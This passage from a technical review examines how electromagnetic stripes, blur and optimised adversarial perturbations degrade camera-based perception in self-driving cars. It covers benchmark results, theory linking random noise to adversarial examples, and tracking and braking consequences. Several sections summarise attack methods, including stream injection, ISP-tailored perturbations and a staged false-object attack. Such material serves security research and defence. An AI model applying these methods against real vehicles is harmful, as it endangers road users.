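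Noisy images make object detectors miss objects more often than mislabel them. In *GlitchHiker*, a single stripe made objects vanish almost three times as often as it changed a label. Image classifiers, by contrast, always assign a label to the whole picture, so any error is a wrong class.

### Simulated stripes

In *Modeling Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Camera-based Smart Systems*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) simulate stripes by deleting rows from the raw data and then processing the rest as a camera would.

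To check their simulation, Zhang and colleagues displayed 100 photographs on a monitor and filmed them with and without real interference, which produced an average of 3, 6 or 15 stripes. They worked out which rows each attack had removed, deleted the same rows from the undisturbed recording, and measured the structural similarity between the real and simulated attacks. It was about 0.9, roughly the same as between two undisturbed recordings of the same photograph, while deleting random rows gave only 0.5. After colour reconstruction, the real and simulated pictures scored 0.80, compared with 0.87 for two undisturbed ones. They attribute this gap to coloured dots in the real pictures, which the simulation lacks.

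They also ran eleven detectors on both sets and found no statistically significant difference in the scores. The paper's abstract calls the effects indistinguishable, which is too strong. Scores vary widely across eleven very different detectors, so a test on the pooled scores would miss a moderate difference between real and simulated stripes. The similarity measurements are better evidence.

The researchers then added 1 to 20 randomly placed stripes to images from public datasets and tested three models on each of five tasks. *Instance segmentation* means tracing the outline of each object, and *depth estimation* means using a picture to compute how far away each point in the scene is.

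| Task | Measure | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | mAP | YOLOv8, 70% to 57% | Mask R-CNN, 69% to 34% |
| Instance segmentation | mAP | RTMDet, 60% to 54% | Mask R-CNN, 53% to 25% |
| Image classification | Accuracy | Inception v3, 68% to 57% | ResNet50, 71% to 49% |
| Face recognition | Accuracy | AdaFace, 87% to 81% | FaceNet, 45% to 35% |
| Depth estimation | Structural similarity | Depth Anything, 0.94 to 0.94 | BTS, 0.93 to 0.91 |

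Zhang and colleagues suggest that detection and segmentation degrade most because they require precise positions as well as labels. But models within a task differ so much that the choice of model may matter as much as the task. Public datasets also contain processed images, which the researchers had to convert back into estimated raw data. They report that this conversion alone typically reduces performance by 5% to 20%, so it may account for part of the smaller drops.

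Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, avoided the conversion by exchanging colour values directly in the finished picture. Using twelve detectors, they compared the results with the same real attack pictures and again found no significant difference. They then took 10,000 driving pictures from BDD100K, a large American dataset, and added stripes to three quarters of them. They ran the pictures through three networks that detect vehicles and mark the drivable part of the road. The table gives the average relative loss over the three networks.

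| Conditions | Vehicle detection, 1–6 stripes | Vehicle detection, 7–12 stripes | Vehicle detection, 13–20 stripes | Drivable area, 13–20 stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | −22% | −53% | −71% | −14% |
| City street | −10% | −36% | −59% | −13% |
| Residential street | −12% | −38% | −61% | −13% |
| Clear weather | −14% | −41% | −66% | −13% |
| Rain | −12% | −37% | −56% | −11% |
| Daytime | −13% | −40% | −63% | −13% |
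| Night | −15% | −39% | −64% | −12% |

The number of stripes mattered far more than the weather or the time of day. The loss was greatest on highways, which Liao and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the scene. They suggest that cluttered city streets make the networks rely on finer details. Another possible explanation is that highway vehicles are often far away and therefore small in the picture. The three networks date from 2022 to 2024.

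### Shifted boxes, broken segmentation and wrong distances

When a camera loses rows, everything below them moves up in the picture. Zhang and colleagues correct a labelled box by moving its centre up by the number of rows lost above it and reducing its height by the number lost within it. Twenty stripes mean about 40 lost rows, so an object near the bottom of the picture appears some 40 pixels too high. A detector can outline the object perfectly and still give the wrong position for it on the road.

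An error in height can become an error in distance. On a flat road, a camera at height $h$ with a focal length of $f$ pixels sees the base of a car $y$ pixels below the horizon, and the car's distance is

$$d = \frac{f h}{y}$$

If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and is mounted 1.5 metres above the road, a car whose base appears 100 pixels below the horizon is 15 metres away. If the car appears 20 pixels higher and the software assumes a fixed horizon, it calculates a distance of 1,500/80 = 18.75 metres, which is 25% too far. The method used by Liao and colleagues recolours rows without removing any, so it does not include this shift.

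Noise can also make bounding boxes less accurate, even when it doesn't shift the image. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Faster R-CNN lost 5% of its usual mAP and 11% of a stricter version, which averages over required box overlaps from 50% to 95%. The stricter score fell by a larger proportion for all six detectors, so some of the objects they still found had poorly placed boxes.

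The small average loss in drivable-area segmentation does not reflect some dangerous errors, because the score measures how much of the marked area is correct and a mistake confined to one lane changes it little. Liao and colleagues show one picture in which a network marked the oncoming lane as drivable after the attack, and another in which it missed much of the real drivable area. In the second case, adding more stripes partly restored the original result. They speculate that errors in several parts of the network offset each other, but they did not test this. They selected both pictures as illustrations and do not report how often such errors occur.

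The stripes hardly changed the depth networks' output, which suggests that the networks depend more on shapes than on colours. But structural similarity compares the general pattern of the depth maps rather than measuring the error in metres, so a network could score 0.94 and still give a dangerously wrong distance for one pedestrian.

### What retraining recovered

Zhang and colleagues also retrained three detectors on 700 pictures with simulated stripes and tested them on 300 other striped pictures. As a control, they retrained each detector on the same 700 pictures without stripes. The figures are mean average precision (mAP).

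| Detector | Original, clean pictures | Original, striped pictures | Retrained on clean pictures, tested on striped | Retrained on striped pictures, tested on striped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 51% | 25% | 21% | 36% |
| YOLOX | 63% | 52% | 46% | 55% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55% | 29% | 32% | 34% |

Retraining on striped pictures recovered 42% of the loss for DETR, 27% for YOLOX and 19% for Faster R-CNN. Retraining on clean pictures made DETR and YOLOX worse, so most of the benefit for those two must come from the stripes rather than from additional training.

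The abstract reports a recovery of up to 91%, meaning that after retraining, YOLOX reached 91% of its original score under a stricter overlap requirement. It already had 79% of that score before retraining. The scores were 47% on clean pictures, 37% on striped ones and 43% after retraining.

### When confidence stops matching correctness

The driving software may use a box's confidence score to decide how much weight to give the detected object. Scores are *calibrated* if they match how often predictions are correct. For example, 70 out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 70% should be correct (*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, 2025).

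The usual measure of miscalibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Testers sort the $n$ predictions into groups of similar confidence and calculate

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n} \left| \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ the fraction that are correct and $\text{conf}_b$ their average confidence. If a detector outputs 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.9 and only 60 are correct, the error is 0.3.

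In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), DETR's calibration error rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. Small one-stage detectors, which find and classify objects in a single pass, remained more consistent. These tests used natural conditions rather than injected noise, but they show that a detector's confidence scores can become less reliable when images are harder to interpret.

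Recalibration can adjust the scores without restoring the lost information. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a test on foggy images in which recalibration improved the scores, but fog still made the boxes less accurate. Scores also don't help with missed objects, which are the most common error under interference. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that a missed object has no confidence score at all. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* warns that detectors are often overconfident that an area without boxes is safe.

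### Corruption benchmarks, from ImageNet-C to driving

Researchers usually test robustness by applying standard corruptions to a fixed set of images. ImageNet-C established this approach for image classification in 2019, applying artificial corruptions to photographs at five levels of severity each. Similar tests for object detection soon followed. ImageNet-C's original results are of historical interest because it uses mostly web photographs and networks have changed greatly since 2019, but newer benchmarks still use its five severity levels.

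Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) criticise this scheme in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* because level 3 of one corruption can be much stronger than level 3 of another. Even two versions of "Gaussian blur" do not match. Their benchmark, COCO-Degradation, includes 59 disturbances, 16 of them camera and system failures, and measures how much each level changes the image. It also records the source of each disturbance, because a detector that copes with artificial blur may still fail when the camera moves.

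COCO-Degradation applies one disturbance at a time. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* (2022) found that the losses from combined disturbances do not simply add up, so separate scores for dirt and stripes would not predict how a detector performs with both.

*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) contains 10 short driving videos and 600 corrupted copies, made by applying 12 disturbances at five levels. The sensor noise is independent from pixel to pixel, and none of the disturbances resembles the stripes caused by electromagnetic interference. The videos have no labelled boxes, so researchers cannot use them directly to calculate mAP. Aher also tested a network that rates a camera's health from its images. The ratings followed the severity of underexposure closely (a correlation of 0.77) but not the severity of sensor noise (−0.16).

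### Vision-language models

Some newer driving systems use *vision-language models*, which give written answers to questions about images, and benchmarks such as *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) now test them. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with up to 10 billion parameters on questions about driving scenes with glare, fog, motion blur and partial obstruction of the lens, but did not test electronic noise.

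Accuracy hardly changed on questions from French driving theory tests. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the models answered only 45% to 56% correctly even with clean pictures. Some questions may also be answerable from knowledge of traffic rules alone. An earlier benchmark, DriveBench, showed that such models depend heavily on language patterns when the picture is poor.

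The effects were larger for questions about the objects in a scene. Under glare, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B fell by almost a third, from 42.1% to 29.5%, and its calibration error rose from 49.5 to 63.4 percentage points. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was the sum of its accuracy and calibration error, about 92% without glare and 93% with it. In that case, the model became no less confident as its accuracy fell. Gemma4-E4B behaved similarly.

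DriveFusionQA-4B, a model adapted to driving, scored about one to two points higher on the corrupted pictures, but with 1,117 questions, differences that small could be chance. The score of Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5-10B, also designed for driving, fell from 50.0% to 45.1% under glare and to 43.6% with a partly blocked lens.

### Whether larger and newer models are sturdier

Larger models usually lose less performance on degraded images. Pathak and colleagues measured the share of its original score that each detector kept on such images, and found that this share correlated with model size at 0.66 to 0.78, depending on the disturbance and dataset. Under strong pixelation, the tiny version of the transformer detector MM-GDINO kept about 60% of its score and the large version about 70%. YOLO-World, which uses convolutional filters instead of a transformer, kept 14% in its smallest version and 27%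 in its largest.

The advantage seems to come mainly from the *backbone*, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. Detectors with similar backbones were similarly robust even when their designs otherwise differed, and the benefit of extra size levelled off among the largest. More training data had only a weak effect, and text prompts did little to make up for damaged visual features.

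*YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* likewise found that the smallest YOLO models were the least robust to noise. The YOLO version made little difference, so a small new model is not necessarily more robust than a large old one.

Using a transformer does not guarantee robustness either. The original DETR, from 2020, lost half its score under simulated stripes in tests by Zhang and colleagues, whereas YOLOv8 lost 19%. The more recent DINOv3 also failed under interference in the face-recognition experiment by Fitzsimmons and Czajka. Robustness to blur or pixelation may not carry over to electromagnetic stripes, and none of these experiments tested stripes on the large detectors that Pathak and colleagues studied.

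## How injected noise differs from a digital adversarial example

A vision network can often classify an image correctly despite clearly visible random noise, yet get it wrong after a change too small for anyone to notice. The small change works because someone has chosen it for that network. A *digital adversarial example* is an image whose pixel values have been changed by an optimisation to make a given network err. For the simplest kind of classifier, a short calculation shows how much more effective a chosen change is than a random one.

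### Random and aligned changes

A linear classifier multiplies each of a picture's $d$ values by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i + b$$

The label depends on whether the score $s$ is above or below zero. Suppose that noise adds an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value. Each error changes the score by $w_i$ times its size. The variances of independent errors add up, so the score typically shifts by

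$$\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma^2 w_i^2} = \sigma \lVert w \rVert$$

where $\lVert w \rVert$, the length of the weight vector, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Some errors raise the score and others lower it, so most of their effect cancels.

Measured in the same way, the noise has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. An attacker who knows the weights can use a perturbation of that length but make each change proportional to its weight, so that all the changes push the score in the same direction. The shift is then

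$$\sigma\sqrt{d}\,\lVert w \rVert$$

which is $\sqrt{d}$ times as large. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the factor is about 388. Equivalently, the aligned perturbation needs only 1/388 of the length to shift the score as far as the noise typically does.

As a smaller example, suppose a picture has 10,000 values, each with a weight of +1 or −1. If every value changes by one brightness level in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by 100. If every value still changes by one level, but each change has the same sign as its weight, the score shifts by 10,000.

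About once in 740 attempts, random noise moves the score in the harmful direction by at least three times its typical shift. With fresh noise in each frame and 30 frames a second, this would happen about every 25 seconds, but a tracker can often follow an object through a single bad frame.

### From linear classifiers to deep networks

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) distinguishes robustness to random noise from robustness to adversarial perturbations, using linear and quadratic classifiers as examples. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the result to deep networks.

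A deep network divides the space of all possible pictures into regions, one or more for each label. The border between them is the *decision boundary*. Where it is nearly flat, the network behaves much like a linear classifier. The 2016 paper proves that if the boundary's curvature is small enough, random noise has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest perturbation that changes the label. This condition is demanding because the boundary must stay nearly flat over the longer distance that random noise needs to reach it, and the curvature that the proof permits shrinks in proportion to $1/d$.

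The paper also covers an attacker who cannot set every value separately but can combine $m$ fixed patterns in any proportions. If the patterns are random, the best combination must be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest possible perturbation. The factor falls to 10 when $m$ is 1% of $d$, but it is still about 123 with ten patterns and 150,528 values.

The researchers checked this formula on LeNet, VGG-F and VGG-19, using 1,000 images for each combination of network and dataset. For values of $m$ from $d$ down to $d/100$, the average perturbation length was within 10% of the prediction. They also built a perturbation from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in random sizes and positions, with about one pattern for every 228 image values. The network misclassified the picture, although the words were too faint to see.

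These networks are image classifiers from before 2016, so the measurements do not show how flat the boundaries of current networks are. An object detector also has to place boxes, which the theory does not cover.

### From an error rate in noise to a nearby error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied the same geometry in reverse. They used a network's error rate in random noise to calculate how far away its nearest error should be.

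Suppose that the boundary is flat and that a fraction $\mu$ of noisy copies of a picture fall on the wrong side of it. The distance from the clean picture to the boundary is then

$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction $\mu$ of the curve to its left. For an error rate of 1%, this point is −2.33. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the nearest error is about 0.23 away.

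The distance is small only relative to the noise. CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures, has 3,072 values per picture, so this noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54. A network that misclassifies only one in a hundred such noisy pictures would therefore have an error more than 20 times closer to the clean picture than a typical noisy picture is. Random noise is unlikely to hit that error because it lies in one particular direction.

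Ford and colleagues compared the formula with several networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Most results were close to its predictions. In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. However, a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. A calculation for one wrong label can therefore greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

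A related result holds for a boundary of any shape. If a network has an error rate of $\mu$ (below one half) in this kind of noise, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within the distance $D$ of an error. The typical noisy picture is farthest from an error when the boundary is flat. The result applies to pictures that are already noisy, such as those from a camera under attack, but only if the noise is independent and follows a bell curve. Randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of each picture, relies on similar geometry.

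The connection also appeared in training. Networks trained on noisy images became moderately more robust to optimised perturbations, and training on optimised perturbations made networks more accurate on noisy images. Neither method helped in every case. On images with the most severe loss of contrast, a CIFAR-10 network trained on optimised perturbations was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary network. A handwritten-digit network trained the same way became more robust to small perturbations but no more accurate on noisy images, because its decision boundary was far from flat.

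### Where stripes and blur break the assumptions

Camera noise is not entirely independent by the time it reaches a network, since demosaicing computes two of every three colour values from neighbouring pixels. Stripes depart much further from independence. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, give a formula for correlated noise. For a linear classifier, the factor $\sqrt{d}$ becomes, apart from a constant,

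$$\frac{\lVert w \rVert}{\lVert \sqrt{\Sigma}\, w \rVert}$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the errors vary together, scaled so that the noise has a typical length of 1. The more strongly the noise pattern matches the classifier's weights, the smaller the factor and the more harmful the noise.

Suppose that striped noise adds one random offset to each row of a 224 × 224 picture, shared by all 672 colour values in the row. If the weights in each row add up to zero, as they do in a filter for vertical edges, the offsets don't change the score. If all the weights in a row are equal, the offsets shift the score √672, or about 26, times as far as independent noise of the same strength. An aligned perturbation then shifts the score about 15 times as far as the noise, instead of 388 times. Stripes can therefore be much more or much less harmful than independent noise, depending on the network.

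Franceschi and colleagues expect the factor to stay near $\sqrt{d}$ when the weights have no special relation to the noise. A driving network's weights may be related to striped noise, because the network has learned to use horizontal edges such as kerbs, bumpers and stop lines, which stripes resemble.

The purple stripes caused by lost rows also depend on the scene, because they swap the picture's own colour values. Blur depends on the scene even more, since the change it makes (the blurred picture minus the sharp one) is zero in uniform areas and largest at edges. Once the motion path is fixed, nothing about this change is random, and it damages the details that detectors use.

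Flatness also fails because the disturbance is so large. Franceschi and colleagues call a boundary *locally approximately flat* if, within a certain distance of the picture, it lies between two parallel planes. Beyond that distance, it may have any shape. A set of stripes that changes a third of the 150,528 values by 0.2 has a length of about 45, more than 200 times the distance at which Ford and colleagues found the "miniature poodle" error. We can infer little about what the network does that far away from a flat approximation near the clean picture.

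### Noise and optimised perturbations on driving models

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested random noise and optimised perturbations on two driving tasks. The first was estimating the distance to the car ahead with Supercombo, the network in the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. In that task, they altered only the part of each video frame that showed the car. The second was finding stop signs with the detector YOLOv8.

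Two of the optimised methods use the *gradient*, which shows how a small change in each pixel value would affect the network's error. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) changes every value by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the error, as the attacker did in the example with weights of +1 and −1. *Auto-PGD* takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and adjusting the step size.

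| Perturbation | Distance error, car within 20 m | Distance error, car at 20–40 m | Stop signs: mAP | Stop signs: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 0.30 m | 0.01 m | 70.5% | 63.1% |
| FGSM | 18.34 m | 4.25 m | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| Auto-PGD | 34.45 m | 8.43 m | 95.1% | 89.3% |

The distance errors follow the order the theory predicts. Since a distance cannot be negative, an average error of 34 metres for cars less than 20 metres away must come from overestimates. With that error, a car 15 metres ahead would appear about 49 metres ahead. Chen and colleagues suggest that the errors are largest at close range because the car, and therefore the perturbation, covers more of the picture.

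The average errors for random noise are small, but the errors in single frames may be larger. Some averages elsewhere in the paper are negative (one is −24.18 metres), so overestimates and underestimates can cancel. If noise made the estimated distance alternate between 2 metres too far and 2 metres too near, the average error would be zero, but the car might still brake and accelerate erratically.

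For stop signs, however, random noise did about as much harm as FGSM and far more than Auto-PGD. Precision under noise was still 95.9%, so the detector rarely reported false signs, and most of its errors were missed signs. Chen and colleagues note that Auto-PGD seemed to have limited effect in this task, where the detector had only one class of object to find.

The best perturbation of a given size does at least as much harm as random noise of that size, because the optimisation could have chosen the same pattern. Random noise therefore did more harm here either because Auto-PGD failed to find a good perturbation, for example because it was increasing a different measure of error from the one in the table, or because the noise was larger. The figures rank the methods only as Chen and colleagues set them up. Measuring the factor of $\sqrt{d}$ would require perturbations of equal length.

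### What each attack requires

Researchers classify these attacks differently. The survey by Zhang and colleagues separates direct physical attacks on sensors from adversarial attacks that manipulate sensor data. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, distinguishes digital from physical adversarial attacks and counts an optimised sticker on a traffic sign as physical. The table compares noise from a sensor-level attack with an optimised perturbation that an attacker writes into the data.

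| | Noise from a sensor-level attack | Digital adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | None for random noise, but often knowledge of the camera | The model's gradients, a similar model, or repeated access to its outputs |
| Control over pixels | A few quantities, such as the height and number of stripes | Every value separately |
| Access | Closeness to the camera or a clear view of it | Ability to write to the image data |
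| Timing | Synchronisation only if the position of the damage matters | A new or adapted perturbation before each frame's deadline |
| Persistence across frames | As long as the signal reaches the camera, though the pattern may drift | As long as the perturbation follows the changing scene |
| Visibility | Usually obvious in the picture | Often too faint to see |
| Transfer between models | No dependence on one model, but very unequal effects | Often much weaker on other models |
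| Physical traces | A lamp, transmitter or loudspeaker, and sometimes damaged data | No device at the roadside, but altered software or a device on the cable |

An attacker can optimise a perturbation without the model's weights. *SimBA*, another method that Chen and colleagues describe, picks a random pattern from a fixed set, tries adding or subtracting a little of it, and keeps the version that lowers the model's confidence in the correct label. The patterns are chosen at random, but keeping only the useful changes lets them accumulate instead of cancelling. If every step has length $\varepsilon$, the perturbation after $T$ steps is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$ long. The attacker does need to see the model's output, and someone at the roadside with a lamp usually can't.

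The visibility of the noise matters less in a car than in a photograph, because nobody checks the camera frames before the software acts on them. The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives its lowest intensity grade to errors that are either unobservable or indistinguishable from ordinary faults. An obvious stripe could therefore get the same grade as an invisible perturbation if investigators would mistake it for the effect of a loose cable.

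The survey also grades *precision*, the attacker's control over the error. Any attack that depends on uncontrolled conditions, such as daylight or the car's exact position, gets at most a middle grade. This limit applies to most sensor-level attacks. A perturbation in the data stream does not depend on the weather in the same way, although the attacker still has to allow for whatever the camera sees next.

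### Altering the digital stream

An attacker who can write to the video stream, through compromised software or a device on the camera's cable, can add either random noise or an optimised perturbation. Radio interference leaves data packets with wrong checksums, but an attacker who writes complete packets can calculate correct checksums for the altered values. A checksum detects accidental errors but does not prove who sent the data. The attacker can also change isolated pixels, instead of whole rows as with radio interference.

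Optimised perturbations have to keep up with the video. *CAP-Attack* does this by carrying the perturbation over from one frame to the next and adjusting it as the car ahead moves or changes size in the picture. It also confines the perturbation to the box around that car. In Chen and colleagues' distance test, it caused an average error of 29.62 metres for cars within 20 metres, slightly below that of Auto-PGD. Optimisation is therefore difficult but possible within a deadline of a few dozen milliseconds.

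*Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad et al., 2024) reviewed 42 security papers and rated the published attacks using a car-industry standard for cybersecurity risk. It found that attacks on later stages of image processing generally have a greater impact but are often less feasible, particularly when the attacker must first break into other components.

One attack in their review injected false image data into the connection between the camera and the processor. They rated its impact as major but its overall risk as low, because it required specialised hardware, several experts and direct access to the camera. An attacker who already controls a networked computer in the car would not need that hardware. The ratings are expert judgements of attacks published up to 2024 and do not estimate how often anyone would attempt them.

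### Perturbations that must survive the image signal processor

Where an attacker breaks in also determines how the perturbation is processed afterwards. Peri and Wool's test car sent raw frames, so anything an attacker wrote into them would still pass through an image signal processor (ISP). Demosaicing, noise reduction and sharpening can weaken a carefully chosen pattern, amplify it or turn it into a different one.

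Phan, Mannan and Heide (*Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, 2021) designed perturbations for raw camera data that still work after the camera's image signal processor (ISP) has processed it. Optimising these perturbations requires knowing how a change in the raw data affects the perception network's output, but the inner workings of commercial ISPs are secret. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to imitate each ISP, then trained it further on perturbed versions of the images they intended to attack. Without the second step, the imitation's output looked right, but the resulting perturbations often failed on the real hardware.

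They displayed 1,000 ImageNet pictures on a monitor, photographed them, and added the perturbations to the recorded raw files. Two hardware ISPs and two simple software ones then processed the files for the same classifier, ResNet-101. An attack succeeded if the classifier output a specific wrong label, chosen at random. For a second version of the attack, they also required that the perturbation have no effect with the other three ISPs. The transfer columns show how often the classifier erred with those ISPs.

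| ISP under attack | Ordinary attack: success | Ordinary attack: transfer | ISP-specific attack: success | ISP-specific attack: transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius Myriad 2 (hardware) | 93.5% | 28.4–39.7% | 92.2% | 0–4.3% |
| ARM Mali C71 (hardware) | 94.4% | 14.5–34.3% | 93.8% | 0–4.8% |
| Demosaicing and smoothing | 97.3% | 18.9–94.3% | 97.3% | 0–4.7% |
| Demosaicing only | 98.2% | 23.3–40.4% | 98.2% | 0–4.8% |

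An image signal processor (ISP) makes optimised perturbations depend on the particular camera, but does not reliably remove them. Even the ordinary attack usually failed on ISPs other than the one it was designed for. The exception was the pair of software ISPs, between which the attack transferred mainly in one direction. Perturbations designed to survive smoothing worked in 94.3% of cases without it, but those designed without smoothing worked in only 40.4% of cases with it.

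Phan and colleagues changed the raw files in software after the camera had taken the picture, although they call this a physical attack. A real attacker would need the same access to the data. In another experiment, they optimised the picture on the monitor for one lens. The success rate was about 90% with that lens, and the transfer rate to the other lens was less than 10%. That attack changes the scene, so it is not noise injection.

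Random noise doesn't rely on a precise pattern that processing could destroy, but processing can still change its effect. Ford and colleagues found that a classifier trained on noisy pictures correctly identified 57% of pictures with severe noise, but only 10% when the same kind of noisy pictures had been saved as JPEG files. The changes from JPEG compression were hard to see, and nobody had optimised them to fool the classifier. A test that adds noise to finished pictures may therefore give a different result from one in which noise enters before the ISP.

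### Physical signals tuned to a network

An attacker can also search for the lamp or transmitter settings that cause a chosen error. Jiang and colleagues searched among simulated stripes, then reproduced the best one by radio. Yan and colleagues searched among laser stripes on traffic lights, and *Poltergeist* searched for harmful blurs. Like digital adversarial examples, these attacks use feedback from a network, but they can adjust only a few quantities.

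With four adjustable quantities and 150,528 image values, the result on partial control gives $\sqrt{d/m} \approx 194$, so the perturbation would have to be roughly 194 times as long as the smallest one that works. The true figure could be very different, because stripes and blur are not random patterns and are too large for the flat approximation. But the estimate is consistent with the size of physical disturbances, which are hundreds of times as long as a minimal perturbation and so make up for the attacker's lack of control.

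Controlling the pixels and knowing the network are also separate advantages for an attacker. Drawing a recognisable car into the picture, as in *GhostShot*, requires considerable control but no knowledge of the network. *TPatch* puts most of the optimisation into a printed pattern and uses sound only to activate it.

There is no sharp line in the image between noise and an optimised perturbation. An attacker using random noise has neither feedback nor detailed control, one using a tuned stripe has some of each, and one using a digital adversarial example has a great deal of both. The attacks differ much more sharply in the access they require, since someone with a lamp or a transmitter needs to reach the camera, while someone who alters pixel values needs to reach the data.

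## Effects on the driving of road vehicles

A disturbed image causes a bad manoeuvre only if the detector's error lasts for enough frames for the tracker to accept it, and if the other sensors fail to correct it. The error must also involve something near the car's path and reach the planner in time to change what the car does. Most experiments on camera attacks measure only the detector's output, so their success rates do not show how often an attack would cause a crash.

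### Tracing one attack from the camera to the brakes

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues represent each attack as a *system error propagation graph*, whose nodes are attacks, software errors, and physical consequences such as collisions. Each link has a condition that must hold for the error to spread. They also grade each error by its precision (the attacker's control), continuity (how consistently it recurs), and distance from the victim's car.

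Take the version of the *Poltergeist* attack that creates a false object:

1. The sound blurs the image. Precision is at most medium, because conditions on the road vary.
2. The detector outputs a false object. In the road test this happened in 43.7% of frames on average, so continuity is at most medium.
3. The false object survives sensor fusion, but only if the camera's results outweigh those of the other sensors.
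4. The tracker accepts the object and bridges the frames without it, which can raise continuity to high.
5. The prediction module extrapolates the object's path. If the false object seems to move, a car that is still some way off may appear to be about to cut in.
6. The planner brakes because the object, or its predicted path, is close to the moving car.

The survey gives the first three steps for this attack, and the rest follow from its general rules. A false object directly ahead can also cause braking without the fifth step.

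Attackers are limited because noise most easily hides distant objects, which seldom require an immediate response. Some errors also matter only in particular situations. For example, a delay in detecting another car is dangerous only at certain relative speeds.

Real driving software has further features that can block an attack and that simplified tests leave out. Baidu's Apollo uses its neural path predictor only for close objects on roads without clear lane markings. It smooths the paths of tracked objects before predicting them, and may make no prediction for an object that moves too slowly. An attack that works on the predictor when tested alone may therefore have no effect in Apollo.

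The graph shows which routes are possible, but assigns no probabilities to them. Fifteen researchers reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well. They rated the treatment of uncertainty lowest, and only 53% approved of it.

### How long a tracker can bridge a gap

At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), a car whose camera runs at 30 frames a second travels 0.67 metres between frames. If the camera loses 15 frames in a row, the car travels 10 metres in half a second without new images.

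The effect depends on when the gap occurs. Suppose that a pedestrian becomes visible 45 metres ahead, that the tracker needs four consecutive detections to accept a new object, and that the car brakes at $a = 6$ metres per second squared. Its braking distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 6} = 33.3 \text{ metres}$$

Normally the tracker accepts the pedestrian after another 2.7 metres, and the car stops with 9 metres to spare. If noise hides the pedestrian in the first 15 frames, only 32.3 metres remain when braking begins, and the car hits them at about 3.5 metres per second. The calculation ignores the time the software and brakes need to respond, which would make the impact harder.

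The same 15 frames may do no harm if the tracker has already accepted the pedestrian, because it then extrapolates from the last known position and speed and deletes the object only after a set number of consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compares three such settings. The last column is calculated for a speed of 20 metres per second and a frame rate of 30 frames a second.

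| Tracker settings from | Detections needed to accept an object | Misses before deletion | Distance covered before deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware.AI | 3 | 5 | 3.3 m |
| Baidu Apollo | 4 | 6 | 4.0 m |
| A research paper | 4 | 40 | 26.7 m |

A gap of 15 frames makes the first two trackers delete the pedestrian and start again, while the third keeps its track through the gap. But a tracker that keeps unseen objects for longer also keeps false ones for longer, and its position estimates can drift further. If the car ahead starts to brake at 6 metres per second squared just as the images fail, a tracker that assumes constant speed misplaces it by 0.75 metres after 15 frames and by 5.3 metres after 40.

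Scattered misses do much less harm than consecutive ones. If a detector independently misses an object in half of all frames, the chance of missing it in six given consecutive frames is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. At a miss rate of 90%, the chance is 53%. Real disturbances often affect neighbouring frames in the same way, which makes long runs of misses more common than if misses were independent.

A tracker can lose an object that the detector finds in every frame if the detector briefly mislabels it. Using recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and deleted the car and its movement history. The prediction module then had too little data to forecast a path. The researchers edited the labels directly, so the example shows a weakness in the tracker rather than a complete attack on a camera.

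### Attacks that fool the detector but not the car

Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks on stop-sign detection would make a car run the sign. The attacks used printed patches rather than injected noise, but the later stages of the car's software handle a missed detection the same way whatever caused it.

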